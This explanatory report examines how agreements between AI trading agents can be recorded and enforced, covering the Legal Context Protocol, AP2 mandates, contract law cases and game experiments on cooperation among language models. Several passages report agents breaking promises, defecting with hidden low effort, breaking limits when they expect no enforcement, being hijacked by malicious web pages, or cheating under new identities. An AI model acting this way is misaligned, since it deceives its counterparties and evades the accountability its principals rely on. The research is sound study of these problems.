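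Suppose the seller in the data example promises that 95% of the entries will be accurate, gives the buyer 14 days to reject the data, and sends disputes to arbitration in New York. Under the protocol, the seller first puts a small file at a fixed location on its website. According to the crypto research firm Four Pillars, which examined the released specification and its code repository, this file needs to contain only the address of the seller's terms. The address must use a secure web connection, so that the website's security certificate ties the terms to the seller's domain name. The Legal Context Protocol's pre-launch draft, *The Standard*, also requires the terms to be a separate file that anyone can download, because the text of an ordinary web page may change from one visit to the next.

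If the seller also publishes a hash of the terms, the purchase goes as follows:

1. The seller's offer includes the hash.
2. The buyer's agent downloads the terms and computes the hash itself.
3. If the two hashes differ, the agent stops.
4. If they match, the agent saves a copy of the terms and pays.
5. The seller sends a receipt that contains the same hash.

Four Pillars explains why the hash belongs in the offer. If it appeared only on the receipt, the seller could change the terms after the agent had read them, and the agent would find out after paying. At least one side also needs to save a copy of the terms, because the hash proves nothing without the text and nobody can reconstruct the text from it. When the seller later publishes new terms, the hash on the receipt still identifies the ones that governed the purchase.

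How firmly the hash is attached to the payment depends on the payment system. The Legal Context Protocol's *On-Chain Binding Patterns*, another draft, describes several methods. The firmest methods put the hash in one of the payment's own fields on a public ledger, or send the payment through a smart contract that logs the hash. An auditor who has only the payment can then recover the hash. Alternatively, someone can publish a separate statement afterwards that links the two, but this method depends on someone doing so. A seller can also keep the link only in its own database. Settling a dispute about which terms applied could then depend on comparing the seller's database with the buyer's saved receipt.

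A signature adds explicit consent. The buyer uses its key to sign the hash together with a timestamp and details of the deal, such as the amount. In an example from the Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix A*, a purchasing agent tries to commit its company to spending $25,000 a year with a supplier. The agent may sign alone only below $10,000, so the company's software passes the agreement to an employee, who reads and approves the terms before the agent signs.

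The protocol sorts these features into four levels:

| Level | What the seller provides | What the record can show | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Informational** | Terms at a fixed location | Where the buyer could find the terms | Whether the seller has changed them since |
| **2. Provable** | A hash of the terms | The exact text on offer | Whether the buyer expressly accepted it |
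| **3. Signed** | A request for a signature | That the holder of a key accepted that text at a certain time | Whether the signer had authority |
| **4. Integrated** | Links to services for disputes, returns, escrow or identity checks | The agreed forum and governing law | Whether each side performed, and whether the loser can pay |

The drafts require only the file with the address of the terms. Hashes, signatures, dispute clauses and escrow are optional, and the pages on the four levels are labelled "advisory". A seller can therefore comply in full and still leave the buyer without proof of the terms. A buyer that wants proof has to insist on it, as in the worked example, where the buyer's policy sets a minimum level for each kind of purchase.

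That policy also explains why two accounts of the protocol seem to conflict. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) reports that the protocol halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them, while the association insists that the protocol sits outside the payment path and cannot block a deal. In the worked example, the buyer's software stops the purchase on the buyer's instructions.

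Adoption is uncertain. Four Pillars, which discloses that it may hold tokens in the projects it covers, points out that nobody penalises a seller for publishing nothing and that publishing helps only in the occasional dispute. OpenAI, Stripe and Coinbase, which lead important payment protocols for agents, were not founding contributors and could add the same functions to their own systems.

### What the user authorised

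Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records the user's instructions to the agent, which the seller's terms do not contain. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), a dispute may depend on those instructions because the scope of the agent's authority is a threshold question. A user may give the agent an express task or leave it some discretion, for example by asking for the regular grocery order every Sunday.

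AP2 uses "mandates", cryptographically signed statements of what the user allowed. AP2's current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, describes a Checkout Mandate for the purchase and a linked Payment Mandate for the payment. Each has a receipt, and either can serve as evidence in a dispute. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, says both mandates begin "open", with constraints such as a budget and the permitted means of payment. Once the agent has settled on a purchase, they become "closed" and refer to that purchase and its exact price.

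In the data sale, the buyer's principal might sign an open mandate to spend up to 80 on a data set, and the closed mandate would show a purchase at 75. The Legal Context Protocol record would show the promise of 95% accuracy and the arbitration clause. From these records, an arbitrator could see that the agent had kept to its budget and what the seller had promised, but not how accurate the delivered data was.

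### Attributing the agreement to the principal

These records are of little use unless the law treats the agent's agreement as the principal's. In the United States the main rule comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute of 1999 that nearly every state has adopted. Under section 14, two parties can form a contract through their electronic agents even if no human knew what the agents did or reviewed the resulting terms. The official comment treats an electronic agent as a tool whose user is responsible for its results. The drafters had ordinary automated programs in mind, but they foresaw software that could learn and act autonomously, and they left courts free to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" in light of those abilities.

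Under Section 9, an electronic signature is attributed to a person if it was that person's act. The other side can prove this in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure worked. A good log of keys and signatures is most useful for this proof.

Section 14 defeats the objection that no human looked at the deal, but it does not make every exchange between agents a contract. Ordinary contract law still decides whether the parties consented, what the terms mean and whether a mistake undoes them. For level 1, the Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E*, the drafters' account of the legal position, relies on "browsewrap", the doctrine that someone who uses a website after having a fair chance to read its terms accepts them. Courts developed this doctrine for human visitors, and *Appendix E* acknowledges that there was "no binding authority" on whether an agent's purchase at level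 1 binds its principal. Consent may be easier to establish for an agent that demonstrably downloaded the terms than for a person who never scrolled down to the link. A signature further strengthens the case for consent.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 as a common set of rules, which bind nobody until a country enacts them. Under the Model Law, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed the automated system's actions. The law attributes those actions to the person who uses the system to take them, unless the parties have agreed on another method. A party cannot rely on an action by the other side's system if the other side could not reasonably have expected it and the first party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected.

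### Quoine v B2C2

Courts had already faced this problem with simpler programs. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal decided whether a trade between algorithms was binding when the price was far above the market price. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used a program to trade on it. The programmer had set a fail-safe price for the program to offer when it lacked market data. That price was 10 bitcoin for 1 ether, another cryptocurrency, while the market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

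In April 2017 a fault cut Quoine's platform off from outside prices, and most of the usual orders disappeared. Its software then treated some customers' loans as under-secured and automatically used their bitcoin to buy ether that B2C2 was offering. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would normally have sold for about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its own terms made completed orders irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

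Quoine argued that the trades were void because of a mistake that B2C2 must have known about. A program can't know anything, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted and when. The majority considered the programmer's knowledge from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and whether he meant to exploit such a mistake. They answered no to both questions. They also held that the customers were mistaken about how the platform would work, not about a term of the sale. Quoine was therefore liable for reversing the trades.

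Jonathan Mance dissented. He thought it made little sense to rely on what a programmer had in mind long before the trades, and asked instead what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of them. In his view, any such trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong with the computers, and Mance would not have let B2C2 keep the gain.

A tamper-proof log would have changed nothing in this case, because everyone agreed which trades had happened and at what price. The dispute was about whether the law should hold the parties to them. The majority's test is also hard to apply to agents built on language models. B2C2's program was deterministic, so the same inputs always gave the same result, and a person had typed in the price of 10. If the buyer's agent in the data sale agrees to pay 7,500 instead of 75, nobody on either side may have considered that price until the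 agents logged it. A court could still answer the dissent's question and apply the UNCITRAL rule on unexpected actions, because the seller should have realised that the buyer never expected such a price.

Judges have less difficulty when a company denies responsibility for its own software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had misinformed a customer about refunds, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including fees and interest. The claim was for negligent misstatement, not breach of a contract the chatbot had made, but the tribunal held the company that used the software responsible, as it would be under section 14 and the Model Law.

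### What the law and the record each contribute

In the condition for keeping a promise, *p* × *L* ≥ *G*, the law supplies *L* and the record raises *p*. Suppose again that the buyer takes good data and refuses to pay the 75. The table splits *p* into the seller's chances of getting through each step. The figures are invented, and each chance assumes the seller has got through the earlier steps.

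| | Poor record | Signed and hashed record |
|---|---|---|
| **Reach the principal** | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Prove the agreement** | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| **Prove proper delivery** | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Collect the award** | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| ***p*** | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| **Loss needed to deter breach** | 154 | 93 |

With the better record, the buyer would have to expect to lose only about 18 on top of the 75 it owes.

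A good record can also make the seller's threat to sue believable. Suppose each side pays its own costs, and a claim costs the seller 80 if it has to reconstruct the deal from scattered messages but 30 if it can hand over a signed file. With the poor record, the seller can expect to recover about 37, so it won't sue, and the buyer can work this out. The real value of *p* is then zero. With the good record, the seller expects to recover about 60 at a cost of 30, so suing is worthwhile.

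All of this acts on the principal. An agent that doesn't respond to penalties can still belong to a company that does, and the company decides which agent to use, how much it may spend and when it needs a person's approval. The law therefore has some indirect influence on the agent's conduct, to the extent that the company can control the agent.

### Anonymous, insolvent and foreign principals

If the seller has only one chance in ten of finding the buyer's principal, *p* falls to about 0.08 even with the signed record, and the necessary loss rises to nearly 900. Fisher and McCormack acknowledge that when an agent pays from a pure cryptocurrency wallet, there is "no person, no entity, no jurisdiction, and no recourse". *The Identity Problem*, an article by the law firm FBT Gibbons, therefore ranks the question of whom the merchant is dealing with ahead of consent and authority.

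Their remedy, which they call trust in depth, has four layers: a link from each agent to an identifiable human, a link to the organisation that human represents, a permanent record of the agreement, and a verifiable limit on the agent's authority. No layer is reliable alone, but a fraudster would have to defeat all four. Banks and card networks already do much of the necessary checking, because they have to know who their customers are. A seller could refuse any payment that doesn't go through them.

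This is sensible advice for a company buying software services, but it means refusing to deal with anonymous agents, so it doesn't help the short-lived traders that Xu describes. The Legal Context Protocol doesn't require anyone to follow it, because identity checks are among the optional services at level 4. The security certificate identifies the seller's website but not the buyer.

Better evidence helps less when the buyer is insolvent. If the buyer's principal is a company with 20 in the bank, the seller can prove its whole case and still collect no more than 20. An operator that expects disputes may set up such a company on purpose. The seller could pursue someone richer, such as the agent's developer or the platform that ran it, but would need a legal ground for making them pay. Fisher and McCormack admit that there is little precedent for deciding whether "the entity" behind an agent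 is the company that built it, the one that deployed it or the user who configured it. A seller that can't count on such a claim has to secure the money before it performs, and the protocol lists escrow among its level 4 services for this purpose.

The holders of this view have a better reply for principals abroad. Courts often hesitate to enforce foreign judgments, but the Legal Context Protocol notes that the 1958 New York Convention makes the association's arbitration awards enforceable in more than 170 countries. An arbitration clause in the hashed terms could therefore give a seller in India a practical claim against a buyer in Canada, provided that the buyer has assets in one of those countries. The treaty lets courts refuse enforcement on limited grounds. One is that the parties never made a valid agreement to arbitrate, so a court may still have to decide whether the agent's acceptance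 bound its principal. A signature at level 3 makes that objection harder to sustain. The Legal Context Protocol also acknowledges that consumers may have rights under their own country's law that override the terms.

### Sums too small to litigate

The law is least useful for the tiny payments Xu has in mind. A buyer who receives 100,000 useless answers at a tenth of a cent each has lost only $100. The British Columbia tribunal in the Air Canada case is a cheap forum designed for small claims, and its fees still came to 125 Canadian dollars. The chance that a buyer would bring a claim over such trades is practically zero, however good the record is.

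The Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* describes resolving disputes after a failure as "uneconomic" for large numbers of small transactions. It suggests that a trusted intermediary could compare what the seller promised with what it delivered before the payment settles. Regular trading partners could instead settle their discrepancies in batches, or keep lists of those they will and won't deal with. A batch might also grow large enough to justify a claim. In the worked example, the buyer spends up to $10 on a single call under level 1 but up to $5,000 a month on a recurring plan under level 2. One set of terms covers every charge on the plan.

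These are reasonable substitutes, but the buyer is then relying on the inspection, the escrow or the prospect of further business instead of the threat of a lawsuit. The record is still useful as a statement of what the seller promised.

### Agents that exceed their authority

Now suppose the principal told its agent to spend no more than 80 and the agent signed for 95. The signature is valid and the log is accurate, but the principal says it never agreed to that price.

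If the agent is merely a tool, as in the comment to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, the fault lies with the principal's own equipment and the seller can keep the bargain. The protocol's drafters instead compare the agent to a human representative. A principal is bound by deals it actually authorised or later approved. It is also bound if its own conduct led the other side reasonably to believe that the agent had authority, which lawyers call apparent authority. A private limit of 80 would therefore not usually help a buyer that gave its agent a signing key and sent it out to trade. But if the seller had seen the limit, it could hardly claim to have believed that the agent was authorised to pay 95.

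The Legal Context Protocol puts the limits on an agent's authority in writing. The buyer's policy, which sets what the agent may sign, becomes part of the evidence, and a purchase above the threshold goes to a person. *Level 3* of the protocol states that nobody can repudiate a digital signature on a hashed document, but *Appendix E* is the better guide, because it warns sellers not to assume that a signature settles every question of authority. The buyer also keeps the policy in its own records, where it could lower the limit after the purchase unless it had logged a hash of the policy too.

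An AP2 mandate could prevent this dispute by showing the seller the spending limit in advance. But a seller that knows the buyer's agent may spend 80 has little reason to accept 75.

American payment law tends to hold consumers to what their agents do. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the law presumes that a transfer is authorised if the consumer gave an agent the credentials to make payments, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended. Consumers normally have no claim against the bank unless they had told it they were withdrawing the agent's access, or the bank broke its own security procedures. Goodwin sees more risk in disputes between users and the platforms whose agents pay on their behalf. Some retailers, including Target according to PYMNTS, also treat an agent's choices as the customer's own.

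A strict rule like this makes agreements more credible, because a principal cannot escape a bad bargain by blaming its agent. It also makes the principal pay when a malicious web page has hijacked the agent. Principals can protect themselves by setting lower limits and requiring human approval more often, but they then lose some of the speed they wanted from an agent.

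## The case that agreements also need cooperative agents or lasting relationships

Strict rules about authority make an agent's signature more dependable, but they cannot supply a term that the agents left out. Some researchers think contracts between agents will always have such gaps and that neither software nor courts can close them all. In their view, the agents must be willing to fill the remaining gaps themselves, either because they care about more than their own payoff or because they want to keep doing business together.

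Legal scholars made this point about people long before anyone made it about AI. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) brought it to computer science by comparing a robot rewarded for each box it carries across a room with a person whose contract pays by the box. Neither the reward nor the contract covers a vase that stands in the way. The robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't penalize that, while the person walks around it.

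The person does so because a contract includes more than its written terms. Courts read reasonable terms into agreements, and a worker who breaks the vase may lose the job, get a bad reputation, feel ashamed or have to pay for it. Both sides know this when they sign, so they don't need a clause about vases. The worker also knows that nobody will expect her to finish the job if the employer locks her out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say that a community's norms and institutions, which they call the "normative social order", complete the contract.

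Like Xu, they doubt that outside penalties will carry over easily to AI. But people also punish themselves through guilt, and designers might be able to build something similar by making a system count an action as a loss whenever it predicts that a community would condemn it. A fixed list of values would not be enough, because what a community condemns depends on the situation and on its beliefs. If a system breaks a vase while carrying boxes of equipment for trauma patients, nobody minds, unless the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods.

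*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* is about a designer and a robot that are supposed to share a goal, which two trading agents don't. It also predates today's language models, which have learned from a great deal of human writing about what people expect of each other. A current model would probably know to avoid the vase, but it is less clear that an agent will act on such knowledge when ignoring it would benefit its principal.

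### Situations a contract cannot tell apart

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) formalized the argument about gaps as a theorem in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*. They define a mechanism as any set of rules that a designer could impose on self-interested agents, including fines, bonuses, bans and recommendations. An enforced contract is a mechanism in this sense.

Their model starts with a list of possible states of the world, each with a known probability. The language of the contract sorts the states into groups, called cells, and the contract has to treat all the states in a cell alike. A cell is "incontractible" if no single combination of actions maximizes the agents' total payoff in every state in the cell.

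Suppose the seller in the data sale can use an old format, which costs 60 to prepare, or a new one, which costs 66. The new format is always worth 102 to the buyer. The old one is normally worth 100, but only 92 if the buyer's customers have switched to new software, which has a probability of 0.25. Both agents can see whether the customers have switched, but a court or program can't. The table gives the total gain from the sale.

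| | Customers have not switched (0.75) | Customers have switched (0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| **Old format** | 40 | 32 |
| **New format** | 36 | 36 |

The two states form an incontractible cell because the right format is different in each. A contract that requires the old format is right in the first state and loses 4 in the second, so its expected loss is 0.25 × 4 = 1. Requiring the new format is worse, with an expected loss of 0.75 × 4 = 3. Letting the seller choose doesn't help either, because the seller saves 6 by using the old format every time.

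Huang and colleagues call this kind of loss the cooperation gap. For a mechanism *M* it is

Δ(*M*) = E[*W\** − *W*(*M*)],

where *W\** is the highest possible total payoff in a state, *W*(*M*) is the total in the best equilibrium that self-interested agents can reach under *M*, and E stands for the average over all states. Their Theorem 6 is that the gap is greater than zero for every mechanism the designer could use. For the contract that requires the old format, the gap is 1.

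### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that, under every available mechanism, none of the best outcomes is an equilibrium in some set of states with positive probability. This condition, called Property 5, directly implies that even the best equilibrium is worse on average than the best outcome, because it is worse in those states and at most equal in the others. The theorem therefore adds little to its assumption, and its importance depends on how often Property 5 holds for real contracts.

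An incontractible cell is not enough to make the case hold. In the example, the contract could let the buyer order the new format for a surcharge of 6. The new format is worth 10 more to the buyer if the customers have switched and only 2 more if they have not, so the buyer will order it only if they have switched. The seller then delivers the right format in both states and nothing is lost, although no outsider learns which state occurred. The surcharge is a very simple revelation mechanism, a set of moves and payments designed to get the parties to reveal truthfully what outsiders cannot verify.

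Huang and colleagues prove that Property 5 holds in two kinds of situation where an agent always gains by cheating, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In the first, the available evidence is the same whether an agent did its part or cheated, so payments cannot depend on which it did. The surcharge works because anyone can check a file's format, but it would fail if the buyer paid extra for the seller to check the entries carefully. In the second, an agent gains more by cheating than the largest reward or penalty the mechanism can impose. The data sale comes close to this when the test catches only 30% of worthless files and the deposit is 25.

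Hidden effort and limited penalties are both common in business, so the theorem applies to many real agreements. But Huang and colleagues concede that it fails where a contract can cover everything relevant, or where unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome. They wrote in the preprint that no "realistic" mechanism can eliminate the loss, and in the conference abstract of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that no "common" one can, with each adjective excluding those two cases.

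The concession also explains why another recent theorem seems to show the opposite. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that contracts can always sustain an outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. These contracts attach payments directly to what each player does, so the theorem assumes that somebody can observe the players' actions and make them pay enough, which Property 5 rules out.

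Huang and colleagues add in Corollary 7 that the loss has a floor, the same for every mechanism:

η = *p*<sub>min</sub> × γ,

where *p*<sub>min</sub> is the probability of the least likely state and γ is the smallest loss from any outcome that is not the best. If the surcharge were unavailable, the floor in the example would be 0.25 × 4 = 1. The formula needs a finite number of states, each with a probability above zero. With a thousand equally likely states and the same γ, the floor drops to 0.004. With infinitely many states there may be no floor at all. Every contract would still lose something, but the parties might be able to make the loss as small as they liked by adding terms, and most of them would be happy with that.

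### Agents that care about the total

The remedy in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* is to build prosocial agents, which give weight to the welfare of others as well as their own. Such an agent maximises

*V* = *u* + λ × *W*,

where *u* is its own payoff, *W* is the total payoff of all the agents including itself, and λ is the weight it puts on the total. A selfish agent has a λ of zero.

In the format example, with the price fixed at 75, the seller gives up 6 by using the new format. If the customers have switched, the new format raises the total by 4, so the seller will use it when 4λ is more than 6, or λ is above 1.5. If they have not switched, the new format lowers the total and the seller keeps to the old one. The contract needs no term about formats. But the seller has to know whether the customers have switched, and even a cooperative agent can't make up for a gap in the contract that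 neither agent has noticed. The supporting theorem in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* assumes that the agents can identify the best outcome.

The seller's principal bears the cost, which is 6 in one sale out of four, or 1.5 on average. The buyer gains 2.5 on average. A price of 77 instead of 75 would leave each side 0.5 better off than a sale by a selfish seller. But the buyer would agree to 77 only if it could tell that the seller was prosocial.

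### Experiments with games and a shared lake

Huang and colleagues tested their ideas on five language models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4o, Gemma 4 31B and Grok 4.1 Fast. The models played 27,000 one-off games, each either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, cooperating is best if the other player also cooperates but risky if it might not. The researchers wrote the games as business scenarios, such as one in which two AI companies decide whether to enforce safeguards against fraud.

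In the harder version of each game, the players also chose between high and low effort, and the contract could not refer to effort. Some agents had instructions to be selfish, some had instructions to be prosocial, and the rest had neither. They played without a contract, with a written contract that nobody enforced, or with one that a coding model turned into a program. The program could fine players, transfer payoffs or override their choices. The table shows how often the players reached the highest total payoff in the prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort, averaged over the five models.

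| | Selfish | No instruction | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No contract** | 0% | 9.2% | 99.5% |
| **Unenforced contract** | 10.4% | 88.7% | 100% |
| **Enforced contract** | 38.9% | 87.3% | 99.9% |

Under enforced contracts, selfish agents cooperated in 82% of the games, but often with low effort. When Huang and colleagues removed effort from the game, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents under enforced contracts shrank from 60 percentage points to 16, which was not statistically significant. Enforced contracts were thus nearly sufficient on their own when they covered everything that mattered. The 60-point gap also overstates the damage, because it counts only games that reached the best possible total. Agents under enforced contracts earned 63% of what prosocial agents earned without a contract, and 87% in the stag hunt.

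These games are a better test of hidden conduct than of states that a contract cannot distinguish, because it is always best for both players to cooperate with high effort.

In the middle column, models with no instruction about their motives did as well under an unenforced contract as under an enforced one, which is hard to explain if text can't bind an agent. However, a sample prompt for the players includes the instruction "Honor your commitment and follow the agreed terms", so the result may show only that models follow instructions. The same doubt applies to the prosocial agents, which were instructed to maximise the group's total and did so.

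In the other experiment, five agents fished a lake that held up to 100 tons of fish, for up to 12 months. The fish left each month doubled, up to the 100-ton limit, but the lake collapsed if the stock fell below 5 tons. If each agent took 10 tons a month, the lake would stay full and yield 600 tons over the year. In a second version, the regrowth rate varied randomly.

Huang and colleagues ran this simulation 900 times, with zero to five prosocial agents in the group. Averaged over all the contract types, five prosocial agents caught about 120 tons more than five selfish ones, and their lake lasted about four months longer. An unenforced contract added only about 30 tons. Enforced contracts reduced the catch by 28 tons when regrowth was steady and made no clear difference when it varied. They helped selfish groups keep the lake alive for 8.3 months instead of 6.2, but the agents set the catch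 limits much too low and renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which the contract was provably inefficient.

The prospect of enforcement also affected what the agents tried to do. In a smaller test with Grok 4.1 Fast, the researchers kept a limit of 3 tons a month and varied only whether they told the agents it would be enforced. The agents broke the limit 85% of the time when they expected no enforcement and 51% when they expected it. In two-player games, the figures were 27% and 4%. So even if dispositions matter more than contracts in these settings, selfish agents respond to the prospect of enforcement.

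Huang and colleagues also estimated how prosocial each model was from its play without contracts or instructions. The estimate, λ, was close to zero for four of the five models and about 4 for GPT-4o, the oldest. Developers who want prosocial agents will apparently have to make them so deliberately.

### Exploiting a prosocial agent

Prosocial agents are easy to exploit. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 5, 1 and 0, a player whose λ is above 2 cooperates whatever the other does, because cooperating always raises the total payoff enough to outweigh its own loss. Against a selfish player, it gets 0 and the selfish player gets 5. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that one selfish agent can bring down a whole group, and that this agent does better than the others if no other exploiters compete with it.

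A transfer of money leaves the total payoff unchanged, so an agent that cared only about the total, like the prosocial agents in the experiments, would not mind if the buyer of the finished data paid 50 instead of 75, or paid nothing. It would have no defence against hold-up, and few principals would want it to negotiate for them. In Wyse and colleagues' account, by contrast, an agent should pursue the goals its principal has given it and cooperate only when both sides benefit.

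Even a principal that likes prosocial agents would prefer other people to deploy them. *CoopEval* (2026), a study of ways to sustain cooperation between language models, criticizes prosocial methods for depending on well-meaning users and developers. Tewolde, who led the study, simulated a population in which the more successful models spread. Without a mechanism to support cooperation, GPT-4o was the only model that sometimes cooperated, and it died out. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) similarly warns that without real institutional incentives, principals may encourage their agents to break contracts for extra profit.

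Huang and colleagues reply that agents could verify one another before doing business. One agent might read another's source code or check that its prompt contains the prosocial instruction. As with programs that read each other, this works only if the agent actually runs on the code or prompt it shows. An operator could display a prosocial prompt and then delete the instruction. Training prosociality into the model's weights would make it harder to remove, but also harder for a stranger to see. Another option is to test agents' behavior. A LessWrong post, *why another round of prisoner’s dilemma is unlikely to be helpful*, proposes working out which properties of agents make their interactions go well and then measuring those properties. The agent tested would still have to be the same one that later trades.

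Huang and colleagues also mention that human communities watch their members and punish those who cheat. But monitoring and punishment are mechanisms, so prosocial agents seem to need the mechanisms they were meant to make up for. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, including Huang, likewise argue in workshop slides that aligned individuals are not enough without group-level design. Prosociality looks most practical where one organisation runs all the agents or a platform controls their prompts. Between strangers on the open internet, a buyer would be paying for prosociality without being able to check for it.

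### Relational contracts

Selfish agents can also fill gaps if they expect to meet again. Macaulay (1963), in *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers, most connected with manufacturers in Wisconsin. The companies often left parts of their deals unplanned and seldom used legal sanctions to settle disputes. Engineers at one company had several times ordered expensive machines, carefully specifying how to build them without requiring them to produce any particular result. One lawyer was tired of hearing "We can trust old Max" when the real problem was that the two sides had not agreed on anything definite. Macaulay warned that the sample might be badly biased because it included many machinery makers and no food or textile makers.

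These companies had written records. Ten of the 12 purchasing agents said the small print on their order forms frequently conflicted with that on the supplier's reply. They usually treated the purchase as complete anyway, and only occasionally read the supplier's version. The companies kept doing business even though each side had a full written record of terms the other had never accepted. AI agents would notice the conflict at once, and would have to resolve it or agree to leave it open.

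Economists call an understanding of this kind a relational contract, an informal agreement that the parties keep because they value their future dealings. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2002), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, point out that it can depend on facts that are observable but not verifiable, meaning that only the two parties can see them, and on things that would cost too much to specify in advance. Relational contracts also exist alongside formal contracts, even very long ones. Baker and colleagues give the example of General Motors and the United Auto Workers union, which had a 1,700-page contract and covered its important gaps with informal agreements.

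Nobody outside enforces a relational contract, so it has to be worth keeping. If the relationship brings a party the same benefit *v* every month, over and above what it could get elsewhere, the party keeps its word when

*G* ≤ *v* × δ / (1 − δ).

*G* is today's gain from breach, as before. The discount factor δ is what one unit of benefit next month is worth today, allowing for interest and for the chance that the relationship ends first. The right-hand side adds up the benefits of all later months.

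Suppose the buyer purchases a new data set every month at 75, without escrow, and gains 25 each time. If it takes the data and refuses to pay, it saves 75 now, but the seller never deals with it again. The buyer pays as long as 75 ≤ 25 × δ / (1 − δ), so δ must be at least 0.75. If we ignore interest, this means that each month the two must have at least a 75% chance of trading again.

A much lower δ is enough when an agent has less to gain by breaking an agreement. In the format example, the seller saves 6 by sending the old format when the buyer needs the new one. Honouring an understanding to send whichever is better earns the seller 13.5 a month on average, so the understanding holds with a δ of only about 0.31, provided the buyer would leave if the seller broke it. Escrow can help with the larger temptation. If the buyer puts 50 of the price into escrow and owes only the remaining 25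 on trust, the δ it needs falls from 0.75 to 0.5. A self-executing agreement can therefore secure part of the payment while the relationship secures the rest.

Good alternatives weaken a relationship. If the buyer could earn 20 a month from another supplier after cheating this one, it would lose only 5 a month and would need a δ of about 0.94 to keep its word. Baker and colleagues find the same effect in their model of firms. Even a mediocre outcome on the open market can make a better relational contract impossible, because a party that breaks its word can fall back on the market. Software agents that can find a new supplier in seconds will often have good alternatives, which may make them more willing to trade with strangers but less reliable as partners.

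### Agents that are copied, replaced or renamed

In the model of Baker and colleagues, the two parties live forever or end together at a random date. People and companies don't quite fit this description, and AI agents fit it much less well. *Agent Contracts* (2026), a proposal for limiting the resources that agents use, notes that operators typically create an agent for one task and then discard it. Such an agent has no future dealings to consider, so its δ is zero.

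A known end date can be almost as bad. If both sides know that the operator will retire the buyer's agent after the sixth purchase, and nobody else will answer for its debts, the agent has no reason to pay for the sixth. The seller can foresee this and will refuse to deliver the sixth on trust. The agent then has no later trade to lose by not paying for the fifth, so the seller will refuse to deliver that on trust too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier purchase, back to the first.

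When agents are replaced often, the lasting relationship has to belong to the principal. A company can replace its purchasing agent every week and still lose a good supplier if one of those agents cheats. The supplier must be able to tell that each new agent belongs to the same company, and the company must pass on what the old agent knew. A signed log helps with both, but it is less good at preserving understandings that the agents never wrote down, such as the supplier's habit of switching formats without being asked. A new model may also act differently under the same instructions, so the supplier's experience with the old one is only partial evidence of how the new one will behave.

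Renaming lowers the other side of the inequality, the expected loss from cheating. With a δ of 0.9, the relationship is worth 25 × 9 = 225 to the buyer. If the buyer breaks its word and returns under a new cryptographic key, and the seller recognises it with probability *k*, the buyer's expected loss is 225 × *k*. This is less than the gain of 75 unless *k* is at least one third. If the seller recognises one returning cheat in five, the expected loss is 45, so the buyer does better by cheating. Patience does not prevent this, because a patient agent can continue trading under its new name.

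Copying an agent can either weaken or strengthen its principal's reason to keep agreements. Suppose the principal runs a hundred copies of its agent, each buying from a different seller. If the sellers can't connect the copies, every copy can cheat separately, and each seller learns only from its own loss. If the sellers know that the copies share a principal and tell each other about breaches, a single unpaid bill of 75 endangers a hundred relationships worth a total of 22,500. A large operator with a public name therefore has more reason than a small one to keep its agents honest, but also more reason to hide the connection between them if it plans to cheat.

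Passing on information in this way gives an agent a reputation beyond a single relationship. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) cites an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which cooperation between language-model agents rose from 0.19 to 0.85 when agents could cut their links with defectors. This depends on defectors being unable to return under a new identity. Reputation is also harder to use than direct experience. In Tewolde's comparison, repeated play with the same partner increased cooperation more than information about a stranger's past did.

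If agents can create new names for free, sellers have to treat every newcomer as a possible cheat using a new key. They can demand full escrow at first and extend trust gradually, so that an agent would lose a lot by abandoning an established name. Honest newcomers then face full escrow because of the dishonest ones, and an agent that needs only one purchase never gets better terms.

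## Do AI agents keep the agreements they make?

If AI agents kept their word, they would not need escrow, which ties up money, or trust, which takes time to build. Researchers have tested whether they do by having language models play games in which they can gain by breaking their promises. The game software enforces the promises in some of these games, and nothing enforces them in the others.

### Promises that nothing enforces

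Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six one-off games for three to five players. Each prompt contained the rules, an action the model had publicly announced, the other players' announcements and the goal of maximising its own payout. The model then chose its action. The models broke their promises in 56.6% of the scenarios, ranging from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

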